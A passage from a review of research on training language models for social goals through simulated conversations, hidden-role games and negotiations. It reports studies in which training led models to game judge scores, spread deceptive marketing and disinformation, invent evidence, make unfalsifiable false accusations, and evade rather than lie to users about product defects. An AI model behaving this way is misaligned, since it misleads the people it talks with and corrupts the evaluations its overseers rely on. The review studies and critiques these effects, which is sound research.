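The Shapley value averages what each utterance adds over every order in which the two could join the conversation. If the compliment joins first, it adds 5 − 4 = 1. If it joins after the offer, it adds 9 − 6 = 3. The offer adds 6 − 4 = 2 if it joins first and 9 − 5 = 4 if it joins second. So

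compliment = (1 + 3) / 2 = 2

offer = (2 + 4) / 2 = 3

These add up to 5, the improvement from 4 to 9. Two simpler rules give different totals. If we credit each utterance with what it achieves alone, the total is 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves out the extra gain from using both together. If we credit each with what we lose by deleting it, the total is 3 + 4 = 7, which counts that extra gain twice.

A conversation with n utterances has 2ⁿ possible selections of utterances to keep, or 1,024 for ten utterances, and testing each one requires new simulated conversations. Feng and colleagues therefore test at most 200 selections, with two continuations each, and estimate the values by regression. They favour selections that keep almost all or almost none of the utterances, since these are the most informative.

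The values are then rescaled to run from 0 to 10, which loses some of this precision. In one worked example, a character called Mia wants to finish a video game and Benjamin wants help with a speech. Her four utterances have Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3. After rescaling, they become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0, so her closing remark gets 0 even though it helped a little. In the example of the chair, the compliment would get 0 and the offer 10.

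With GPT-4o as partner and judge, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way scored 7.18 on the hard scenarios. Feng and colleagues report this as a 7.5 per cent improvement on Sotopia-RL, which scored 6.68 when they reran its code with the same computing resources. Yu and colleagues had originally reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL. The rerun is the fairer comparison, but the two Sotopia-RL scores differ by about as much as the new method gained. Testing parts of the method separately gives better evidence. The model scored 6.89 with simulated continuations but no Shapley values, and 6.96 with Shapley values but no continuations, so each part seemed to contribute.

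Five expert raters also found the new model's responses more strategic than Sotopia-RL's, scoring them 4.06 and 3.41 respectively on a five-point scale. They considered the new model's division of credit fairer in 67 per cent of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 16 per cent. These ratings don't cover whether the characters achieved their goals, which the main score is meant to measure. Using Shapley values to divide the judge's score fairly doesn't correct any errors in that score.

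Feng and colleagues also found that general reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored below GPT-4o on the hard scenarios. They conclude that social intelligence requires different abilities from analytical reasoning. But reasoning may help once a model has learned to adjust its depth to the conversation. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose among four depths of reasoning, from answering immediately to simulating the effects of several strategies. Yu and colleagues report that it scored 7.50 on the hard scenarios.

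### Training on the whole conversation

Sotopia-RL sets rewards based on the whole conversation, but its reinforcement learning still trains on each utterance separately. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on complete conversations instead.

Their method adds a value network, which forecasts the total reward still to come at each point in the conversation. An utterance gets credit for its own reward plus any change in the forecast:

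credit = R + γV(after) − V(before)

R is the immediate reward, V is the forecast, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 before the buyer compliments the seller. The compliment itself receives a reward of 0.1, and the seller's warm reply raises the forecast to 0.7. With no discount, the credit is 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.3, mostly because the chance of a good deal has increased. The full calculation also adds the credit from later turns, with decreasing weight.

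The immediate reward covers six aspects of each utterance: progress towards the goal, strategic position, sensitivity to the relationship, consistency with the character, coherence and general quality. For each aspect, a judge model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria suited to the situation and calculates the share that the utterance meets. The weights change during the conversation, with rapport counting more at the start and progress towards the goal counting more in the middle. The last turn also receives a reward for the final outcome.

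On 259 scenarios kept out of training, Wang, Wang and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-7B achieved its goal 52.3 per cent of the time, averaged over four partner models. The rate was 42.3 per cent for the untrained model, 47.4 per cent with imitation training and 48.6 per cent with Sotopia-RL. ArCHer, an earlier method for whole conversations that relies on the final outcome, reached 41.6 per cent, slightly below the untrained model. Relationships also improved a little. A trained Llama 3.1 8B model did best of the small models at 59.6 per cent, but GPT-5.5 reached 69.0 per cent without any of this training.

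One of their examples shows how much the score depends on the judge. Ethan wants to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without spoiling the mood. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin proposes a one-minute limit himself, and Ethan gets a goal score of 0. When the trained model plays Ethan, Ethan suggests a timer, Benjamin proposes ninety seconds, Ethan accepts, and the score is 1. The trained Ethan did take more initiative, and Benjamin later asked him to enforce the rule. But Ethan's goal was a faster game, and Benjamin had offered the stricter limit in the conversation that scored 0.

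### One model in every role

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) based their whole method on self-play, with a single Qwen2.5-7B model playing every participant and learning from all of their results. GPT-5 scored each participant on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions at the end of the conversation, and the combined score was that participant's reward. The method distributes this reward over the conversation by estimating credit for each turn, then dividing that credit among the turn's tokens.

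Self-play makes progress hard to see because the buyer and seller improve by the same amount. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the trained model in 100 conversations with the original. GPT-5-Chat, which judged all the tests, rated the trained model above both the original and a Sotopia-RL model tested in the same way. The advantage was larger on qualities that the reward did not cover, particularly willingness to seek a compromise.

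Some of what the model learned is open to a less flattering interpretation. In one scenario, Alex wants fried chicken for dinner and a friend is trying to eat healthily. Playing Alex, the trained model proposes fried chicken tonight and promises a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. A person might well mean such a promise, but a SOTOPIA episode ends before the model has to keep it, and the judge can still give the model credit for the relationship.

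Training also failed easily. If a conversation ended well, every turn could receive credit, including turns in which the model repeated its instructions or mixed several languages. Jiang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate good conversations. They then had GPT-5 check each utterance, withheld the reward from those that failed, and stopped training when too many failed. Without these measures, training produced little of value. The agents in the translation game drifted into nonsense because nothing in their reward depended on the English, but here a single score at the end of the conversation didn't prevent nonsense even though the judge could read every word.

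### Models that learn what the judge likes

A model can write well but have learned to please its judge more than to deal with people, which is harder to notice than garbled text. Two of the studies collected human ratings of goal completion on the hard scenarios. The first three rows below come from Wang, Yu and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, and the last three come from Yu and colleagues, who used GPT-4o.

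| Model | Judge's score | People's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B, SOTOPIA-π | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, utterance rewards for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

SOTOPIA-π improved Mistral-7B by 2.46 points when GPT-4 scored the conversations, bringing it almost level with GPT-4 itself. Human raters also saw an improvement, but of 1.40 points, about 57 per cent as much, and they placed the model nearly a full point behind GPT-4. GPT-4 may give higher scores to conversations in its own style, which the small model had learned to imitate. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by much less than it overrated the trained model's.

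Yu and colleagues found that adding rewards for relationship and knowledge raised the judge's scores by 0.60 and human raters' scores by 0.09. Most of the benefit of using several dimensions, one of the paper's two main ideas, may therefore appear only in the judge's scores.

A simple calculation shows how such a gap can grow. Suppose half of a model's conversations deserve a 5 and half deserve a 7. Independently of this, half end with a warm speech that adds 2 points to the judge's score without improving the conversation. The judge gives the four equally common kinds of conversation 5, 7, 7 and 9, and we keep those with at least 7. The share that deserve a 7 rises from half to two thirds, but so does the share that contain the speech. If a model learns to imitate the kept conversations, its average score from the judge rises from 7 to 7.67, while the average it deserves rises from 6 to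 6.33. Half of the judged gain is real, and the other half comes from giving the speech more often. Random errors in the judge's scores would do less harm, because a model couldn't learn to cause them.

Length seems to be one such pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues found in early experiments that their model's answers kept getting longer without any improvement in strategy, so they added a length penalty. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the published Sotopia-RL model with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a different partner. On the full set of scenarios, Sotopia-RL scored 4.79 for its goals and used about 1,100 tokens per conversation, while an untrained Qwen3.5-4B model scored 4.33 with 300 tokens. The change of partner could account for much of Sotopia-RL's drop from its original score of 8.31.

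Even the part of a gain that people confirm may not be a new social skill. In *ALSO*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to choose an instruction for each turn, such as to cooperate, bargain firmly or withhold information. This raised overall SOTOPIA scores by 16.6 per cent and relationship scores by 83.8 per cent. The models could already follow these strategies, and they did better when the network told them which to use.

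### Winning over a simulated audience

A judge can also reward bad behaviour even when it measures success correctly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Training made the models more successful but also worsened their conduct.

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
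| Elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but the percentages are relative and give little indication of how common it was at the start. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers might be harder or easier to fool.

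A more accurate judge wouldn't have prevented this, because the reward was the audience's approval and the audience really did approve. SOTOPIA's goal score carries the same risk. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can get a negotiator a better deal. SOTOPIA also scores whether agents break rules, but SOTOPIA-π selects conversations by the goal score alone, and Sotopia-RL's reward omits the score for rules.

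Training for goals doesn't always make a model behave worse, though. Wang, Yu and colleagues tested models in a scenario where one character wants to injure somebody. The untrained Mistral-7B expressed the intention to do so in every run, while their best model did in 44 per cent of runs, the same as GPT-4. Models trained with only one of the two stages of imitation still expressed it every time, and used more toxic words than the untrained model. This is weak evidence either way, because it comes from a single scenario with nine runs per model. Yu and colleagues report that their model also stayed safe in separate tests.

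### What more judges and human raters can fix

One remedy is to test with a different judge from the one used in training. Yu and colleagues tried five judges and five partners, and their model kept its advantage with all of them, so the advantage is unlikely to come only from a quirk of GPT-4o. The judges could still share errors, such as overrating long and friendly replies. People in the same study rated the full method almost the same as the version that rewarded only the goal. Jiang and colleagues trained with GPT-5 and tested with GPT-5-Chat, which probably share more errors than most pairs of models.

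Human ratings can reveal shared errors, but correlating them with the judge's scores can miss inflation. Wang, Wang and colleagues had people assess 100 conversations and report a correlation of 0.93 with the judge's goal scores, which is strong evidence that the judge can distinguish better conversations from worse ones. However, a judge that added 1.5 points to every human rating would correlate perfectly with people. In Yu and colleagues' study, full Sotopia-RL had both the highest correlation with people, 0.87, and the largest gap. A useful audit would compare average scores before and after training, as the table of gaps does, to measure how much of the improvement human raters also see.

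Another option is to keep the judge out of training. In Gong and colleagues' method, a larger model proposes two revisions of one of the student model's utterances, one shorter and one with a different strategy. A simulated partner replies once to each version. The student then calculates how much each reply raises the probability of the text of its own goal. For example, the reply "All right, eighty dollars" makes "buy the chair for $80" more likely. The revision with the largest increase per token guides the student's training, and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores only the final tests.

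The resulting model scored 5.61 for its goals on the full set, the best of the methods Gong and colleagues compared, and used about 280 tokens per conversation. It scored lower for relationships than a method trained on preferences between stretches of conversation. The new measure can also be wrong. Gong and colleagues warn that a short commitment may score well but leave the agreement ambiguous, and a seller who says "I would never take eighty dollars" might still raise the probability of the goal.

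Human audits are also limited, because the raters read transcripts of conversations between models. They can notice that a speech achieved nothing or that a deal was vague, but there is no real buyer they can ask whether she later felt cheated.

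## Hidden-role games scored by their rules

The rules of a game such as Werewolf decide who won, so nobody has to judge whether a conversation went well. Players can say anything, but a model rewarded for winning can't earn that reward by writing in a style that a judge likes. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) presents an environment of 22 games that rules can score, ten of them with group conversation. Sap was also the first author of the 2022 proposal for hybrid training.

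In this six-player version of Werewolf, two players are werewolves and know each other, while the other four know only their own roles. Every night the werewolves kill someone. One villager, the Seer, learns each night whether a player of her choice is a werewolf. Another villager, the Witch, can save one victim and poison one player during the game. Every day the survivors each speak once and then vote, and the player with the most votes dies. The villagers win when no werewolf is left, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the survivors.

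Villagers have to work out from speeches and votes who is lying. Werewolves have to talk as an innocent person would while keeping track of what the villagers believe. If the Seer announces what she knows, the villagers can vote together, but the werewolves will probably kill her that night, and one of them may claim to be the Seer too.

Models differ widely in how well they do this. As villagers, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast about three quarters of their daytime votes for a werewolf. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the ten models that He, Zhou and Sap compared, did so 16 per cent of the time, below the 43 per cent expected from random voting.

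Even the stronger models made basic mistakes about who could hear them. In Chameleon, four citizens know a secret word and give one-word clues to prove it to each other, while a fifth player, the chameleon, tries to blend in. A caught chameleon still wins by guessing the word. GPT-4o never gave the word itself as a clue, but in 96 per cent of its games it named the word in the discussion that followed, typically while explaining how the clues fitted. Caught chameleons then guessed correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when nobody had named the word. The prompt didn't warn the citizens that the chameleon could read the discussion, but they could have worked it out, since the chameleon was taking part.

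The case against judges is weaker here. When a language model scored the same games by SOTOPIA's criteria, its average scores ranked the ten models almost exactly as the results did, with a correlation of 0.98. But none of those models had trained on the judge's scores, and in SOTOPIA the gap between judges' and people's scores widened after such training. Some training with similar games still relies on a judge. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), for example, describes a language model that scores the discussions in murder mysteries.

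However, a reward decided by the game's rules provides very little information about any one remark. Suppose a team wins 50 per cent of its games without a certain kind of speech and 60 per cent with it, which would be a large effect for one speech. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 200 games of each kind. Most early work therefore did not rely on the final result alone.

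### Diplomacy and Among Us

Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. The game has no secret teams, but players have to work out whom to trust. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained language model to imitate nearly 13 million messages from people's games. They labelled each message with the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient. During play, a separate planning program chose the moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them.

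The planner learned through self-play, but with an anchor to human behaviour. It gave each move a probability proportional to

(probability in human play) × exp(value / λ)

which has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with λ in place of β. The anchor mattered even without any conversation. In earlier work, a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several people, because it had not learned their norms.

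Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8 per cent, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of players with more than one game. The players didn't know which games included an AI. This remains unusually strong evidence because the opponents were people, but the reward shaped only Cicero's plans. It learned to talk by imitation, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to talk from winning and losing.

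Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model's discussion skills directly, without using any human games. In their version of the video game Among Us, four crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject.

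Between messages, the program asked every living crewmate who the imposter was. To teach listening, training raised the probability that each crewmate gave to the right name. To teach speaking, it rewarded a crewmate for the change that a message produced in the group:

reward = B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter. If three crewmates start at 20, 30 and 40 per cent and a message moves them to 50, 40 and 60, the speaker earns 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6.

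The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model won less than 20 per cent of its games. Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards raised the win rate, and the full method doubled that improved rate. Most of the additional gain came from the listening part of the method. When Sarkar and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a model that could already identify imposters, the model soon lost that ability and voted for everyone with equal probability.

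The trained crewmates accused the right player more often, but they also made up evidence. This is unsurprising, because an invented sighting that turns the group against the true imposter earns the same reward as a real one. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the imposter. This won nearly every game until the imposter adapted. Keeping one crewmate fixed prevented it, because the others could no longer count on every crewmate staying silent.

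### Eight plays of the same deal

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, asked how much a model could improve when rewarded for a game's final result but not for particular social behaviour. They trained Qwen3 models on three SocialGym games, Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. In Undercover, most players share a secret word and two have a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to find through yes-or-no questions.

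The Qwen models first learned to imitate GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, which had already played these games in a tournament. The training data were those three models' turns in the 292 games they won. This taught the Qwen models the required format and some strategy.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model controlled one player. Frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. Each update used 36 deals, each assigning the players' roles and seats. The model played every deal eight times, for a total of 288 games per update and about 52,000 games over the 180 updates of the main run.

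Training then compared the eight plays with each other. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each play an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model wins five of the eight plays and loses three. If we count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484, so

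win: (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77

loss: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29

Any two scores would give the same advantages, as long as a win scores more than a loss. Training makes every turn in the five winning plays more probable and every turn in the three losing plays less probable. Each loss counts for more than each win because losses were rarer. In a hard deal with one win and seven losses, the win gets an advantage of +2.65 and each loss gets −0.38. If all eight plays end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about winning from that deal.

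Comparing plays of the same deal removes much of the luck. A team with an easy set of roles might win whatever it says, and comparing results across deals would reward its speeches for that. But every turn within a play still receives the same advantage, even a foolish one. In Sotopia-RL, giving every utterance the full score made a model worse than imitation alone. Giving every turn the same credit may have worked better here because a foolish speech that doesn't affect the result will appear in losing plays as well as winning ones, so the rewards and penalties for it should roughly cancel over thousands of games.

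He and colleagues tested the models on 720 fixed deals against Gemma-3-27B. Half came from the three games used in training and half from Chameleon and two other games kept out of training. In Spyfall, a spy must hide that she doesn't know the location, and in The Resistance, hidden spies try to sabotage missions. Unlike in training, the model controlled its whole team.

| Model | Wins in trained games | Wins in held-out games |
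|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with strategy advice from GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after imitation and reward | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, for comparison | 64.4% | 56.1% |

Imitation greatly improved scores on the games it covered but barely changed them on the held-out games. The reward stage improved scores on both. The pattern was similar at other model sizes, though the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, gained little on the held-out games. The reward stage raised its score from 48.9 to 80.8 per cent on the trained games, but only from 32.5 to 36.7 per cent on the held-out ones. Qwen3-32B rose from 61.4 to 82.2 per cent on the trained games and from 48.3 to 55.6 per cent on the held-out ones.

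Part of the gain also carried over to games against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent that never appeared in training. Against it, the reward stage raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 46.4 to 57.2 per cent on the trained games and from 31.9 to 37.5 per cent on the held-out ones. In a wider tournament of 17 SocialGym games, all three models improved mainly in the hidden-role games, and the smallest and largest also improved in bargaining. Their results in matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, bluffing games and alliance games did not change significantly.

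### A good run and a bad one

The 54 per cent on held-out games is probably higher than the method usually achieves. When He and colleagues repeated the main run, the second model did just as well on the trained games, at 81.4 per cent. On the held-out games it reached 51.4 per cent after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1 per cent by update 180, slightly below the score of the model trained only by imitation.

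They also trained ten models with a lighter recipe that used half as many games per update. At the end of training, all ten scored higher than the imitation model on the held-out games, but they averaged only 45.8 per cent, and the best reached 50.8. The two full runs averaged 46.3 per cent at update 180. The typical gain on held-out games therefore seems to be about 6 percentage points, compared with 15 in the main run.

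Longer training also made the main run worse on the held-out games. Between updates 180 and 240, its win rate on them fell from 54.4 to 44.7 per cent, while its win rate on the trained games rose from 81.1 to 85.6 per cent. The decline was mostly on the hidden side. Playing the spies in The Resistance, the model sabotaged 98 per cent of its missions at update 180 but 60 per cent at update 240, and its wins fell from 52 to 27 out of 60. The share of caught chameleons that named the secret word fell from 92 to 37 per cent. One said "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed "moo", which was its own clue.

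The researchers chose update 180 because it had the best held-out score. That is a sensible way to get a good model, but it makes the score a biased estimate of how well the model handles new games. A third set of games, not used for training or checkpoint selection, would give a fairer estimate. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and the ten lighter runs avoid the problem because they were all evaluated at a fixed update.

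### One seat, a whole team or both teams

The main method trained one player at a time. He et al. also tried letting the learning model control its whole team, or both teams in self-play. All three approaches started similarly, reaching about 68 per cent on the trained games within 60 updates. Self-play did so without ever training against Gemma-3-27B, the test opponent.

Self-play then collapsed at around update 90. The model's messages ran on until they hit the length limit, and restarting training didn't help. Self-play's best result on held-out games was 42.8 per cent. Whole-team training remained stable and reached 80.3 per cent on the trained games, but levelled off at about 47 per cent on the held-out ones. None of the twelve runs that trained one seat collapsed.

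The difference in stability is convincing. Single-seat training's advantage over whole-team training on new games is less convincing, because a repeat of the single-seat run ended at 38.1 per cent, well below the whole-team result. If two runs of the same recipe can differ by 16 points, a few runs can't establish which recipe is better.

Training one player among frozen teammates should make private conventions harder to form, much as the fixed crewmate did in Among Us. The teammates can't learn a new code, so the model has to say things they already understand. This is a plausible reason for the stability, but the collapsed model produced endless text, which is a different failure from the crewmates' silence.

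### How the villagers won

Players can win more often without reasoning better about each other, so He and colleagues examined how the play had changed. Players on the majority side became better at finding their hidden opponents. The share of their votes cast against hidden players rose from 63 per cent after imitation to 82 per cent at update 180 in the trained games, and from 47 to 64 per cent in the held-out games. They also called for votes against named players in 32 per cent of their speeches, up from 8 per cent.

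In Werewolf, the share of the Seer's speeches that revealed an inspection rose from 35 to 63 per cent. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, compared with 15 before the reward stage. They won 36 of those 37 games.

But much of this coordination was copying. The share of speeches that repeated an earlier one nearly verbatim rose from 19 per cent after imitation training to 43 per cent at update 180. In one game, the Seer announced an inspection and said that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted", which seemed suspicious. The other three villagers repeated this almost word for word, including Shirley, who spoke of herself in the third person. They voted out a werewolf and won.

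Following a well-informed teammate is a reasonable strategy, and repeating her words makes the agreement obvious, but following her would be a poor strategy if she were a werewolf claiming to be the Seer. Judges rated the copied conversations as less believable, which a reward for winning doesn't penalise. The citizens in Chameleon also became careless again, giving away the secret word in 20 per cent of their clues, up from 5 per cent after imitation. This rate also rose in all ten lighter runs.

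### Rewards for reading and influencing others

A month earlier, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had reached a less favourable conclusion about learning from results alone. They trained models on six games: Werewolf, its shorter version One Night Werewolf, Avalon, Secret Hitler, Spyfall, and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong. The model being trained controlled one player, whose role varied, and fixed pretrained models controlled the others. The reward was 1 if that player's side won and 0 if it lost.

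The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 at one point and ended at 0.38. In Avalon, a relative of The Resistance, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in One Night Werewolf it ended close to where it had started. Secret Hitler, in which elections and policies leave a public record, had the highest final average at about 0.63.

In one role, a model did learn reliably from winning and losing. In Avalon, a player called Merlin secretly knows who is evil, and the evil side can still win at the end if its Assassin correctly identifies Merlin. A model that always played the Assassin improved steadily, although it spoke less and less. Its reward depended largely on one inference, so a win was good evidence that the inference was right. For most other roles, a win depends on many decisions by several players.

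Zhang and colleagues therefore tried rewarding more specific skills. For what they call social reading, the model named the players it suspected and received a score for accuracy. In Werewolf, this was the F1 score, which combines the share of suspects who really are werewolves with the share of werewolves it suspects. If Ann and Ben are the werewolves and the model suspects Ann, Ben and Carla, those shares are 2/3 and 1, and the score is

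2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

With this kind of reward, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging which side each Avalon player was on rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. In Werewolf, its score for identifying the werewolves rose from about 0.46 to 0.65. The improvement was largest on later days, when there were more speeches and votes to judge from. This suggests the model was using evidence from the game and had not just learned a better default guess.

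For social influence, the reward depended on what other players did after the model spoke. In one Avalon task, the other players voted twice on a proposed team, before and after hearing the model's message. All five models tested became better at moving the group towards the intended decision. Steering votes towards a chosen target in One Night Werewolf was harder, and the gains varied widely between models.

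A player who influences others can hurt their own team if they are wrong about whom to trust. Before any training, the researchers tested prompts that asked villagers to plan how to influence others, to write down their beliefs about hidden roles, or to do both. Prompting only for influence plans cut Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21 to 12 per cent. Prompting for both raised it to 34 per cent, because the model was more likely to turn the group against an actual werewolf.

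In the final experiment, one model controlled a whole side and learned from a combined reward for reading, influence and certain events in the game, with penalties for badly formatted answers and for leaking hidden information. There was no reward for winning, but the win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 in six-player Werewolf, from about 10 to at least 95 in the nine-player version, and from almost zero to between 65 and 75 in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained villagers also won between 72 and 96 per cent of the time against werewolves played by nine different models.

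These gains are large, but the reward partly measured progress toward winning. It gave points for exiling an adversary, and villagers win Werewolf by getting rid of every werewolf. The final experiment also trained a whole side, while the six-game experiment with win-loss rewards had trained a single player, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the reward.

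Evaluators who didn't know which model had played rated the trained villagers at 2.52 out of 5 for overall value, up from 1.43. Ratings of how human the play seemed rose from 1.64 to 2.00, but that rise could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues describe the evaluators as people but also mention an evaluator that overlapped with one of the opponents, Qwen3.7-Plus, so a model may have supplied some of the ratings.

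### Why the two studies differ

Both groups rewarded a single player for its side's result, but their experiments differed in several other ways.

| | He and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, win-loss experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Imitation of winning turns | No imitation stage reported |
| Games | Three, trained together | Six, trained separately |
| Teammates | Frozen imitation-trained copies | Fixed pretrained models |
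| Comparison group | Eight plays of the same deal | Plays from the same or comparable conditions |
| Measure of progress | Fixed test deals | Average reward during training |

Neither group tested which of these differences matters, so any explanation is a hypothesis. The imitation stage is an obvious candidate because it raised Qwen3-4B's win rate on the trained games by 23 percentage points and reduced incoherent speech from 17 to 5 per cent. The later reward training therefore started from more sensible play. But a good start isn't always enough, since ordinary reinforcement learning in Among Us soon ruined a model that could already find the imposter.

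Repeating the same deal may also have helped by reducing the noise from differences in difficulty between deals. Some of the instability that Zhang and colleagues saw may have been measurement noise. If each point on their curves averaged 16 games, for example, its standard error would be about 12 percentage points, and a high peak would be weak evidence of improvement. Test results on fixed deals would show whether the models were actually getting better and worse.

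Jiang and colleagues provide an intermediate case. They also trained Qwen3-4B to play every role in Werewolf and rewarded the winning side. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. However, the model had first imitated games by human experts, and training needed the same GPT-5 checks and early stopping as their SOTOPIA experiments. One team always wins in self-play, so one side is rewarded even when the game is played badly.

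A direct test would train the same model on the same games with and without the imitation stage, and with and without repeated deals, several times each. The evidence so far suggests that training on game results alone can improve a model's play under favourable conditions, and that rewards for specific skills make learning easier when the game allows those skills to be scored. In Werewolf, the game software records who the werewolves are, so it can score every guess, but few real conversations have a known correct answer to score against.

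### What the hidden players learned

Half of the players' task in these games is to deceive, so rewarding wins will probably train models to deceive. Language models may already be good at this without such training. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) found that in Mafia, a game closely related to Werewolf, mafia members played by language models were consistently harder to detect than those played by humans.

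He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the deceptive speeches in their test games. They gave it every player's role but not the model's stage of training, and required an exact quotation for each label. Hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 22 per cent of their speeches after imitation, 34 per cent at update 180 and 40 per cent at update 240. Over the same updates, statements they knew to be false fell from 13 to 8 and then 7 per cent, excluding Undercover, where hidden players routinely describe a word that isn't theirs.

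The model seems to have moved from lies that the other players could disprove to accusations that they couldn't. A werewolf who misreports yesterday's vote can be caught, but nobody can disprove a claim that a villager seems suspicious. Hidden players also copied what others said. One chameleon repeated a citizen's clue, "wool", and then another citizen's accusation against Laura, whose clue had been "south". Everyone voted for Laura, who was innocent, and the chameleon won.

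These tricks worked mainly on the opponent from training. Against Gemma-3-27B, the hidden side's win rate across all six games rose from 51.9 per cent after imitation to 74.4 per cent at update 180. Against Qwen3.8-27B, it stayed at 37.5 per cent. The majority side's win rate rose by about 16 points against both. This may be because the evidence that exposes a liar is similar whoever is lying, while a successful lie depends on what the particular listener will believe. Training against a wider range of opponents might produce more general deception, which is not clearly desirable.

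The change in how the model deceived also appeared outside the games. *AI-LieDar* (2024) contains 60 scenarios in which an assistant's usefulness to its deployer conflicts with telling a user the truth, for example when it has to sell a product with a known defect. He and colleagues ran 290 dialogues with each version of Qwen3-4B. GPT-6-Luna played the user and judged the assistant's honesty.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Concealed or equivocated | Stated a falsehood |
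|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Reward, update 180 | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Reward, update 240 | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model to imitate the winning turns of stronger models reduced outright falsehood and seems to have increased honesty. When asked about the defective product, the original model said there were "no known issues", while the imitation-trained model mentioned a faulty zipper. The reward stage reduced falsehood further, but the share of truthful responses did not rise because the model replaced false statements with evasions and omissions.

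A test that counted only false statements would have shown honesty improving steadily. The scores come from one judge model and a simulated user, so they are more useful for comparing the four versions than for estimating how often a real assistant would deceive. They also don't show whether users ended up better informed. A customer who gets a vague answer about the zipper may buy the product with the same false belief as one who is told it has no problems.

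## Negotiations scored by what each side gains

Werewolf has a winner, but most conversations between people who want different things end in a deal that is better or worse for each of them. If researchers give every possible deal a value for each side, a program can score the outcome without a judge. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these scores to train a small model on six negotiation games. Their method, SocialRL, is separate from the method of the same name by Wang, Wang and colleagues, which learns from a judge.

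Hua and colleagues wanted to improve assistants that act for someone, for example by haggling over a price. People like an assistant to be open and accommodating, but one that treats a seller the same way may reveal how much its user can afford and give in at the first objection. The untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did both. As a buyer in one game, it mentioned its private target price in 52.7 per cent of its messages. In another, 62 per cent of its opening messages revealed its budget or the most it would pay.

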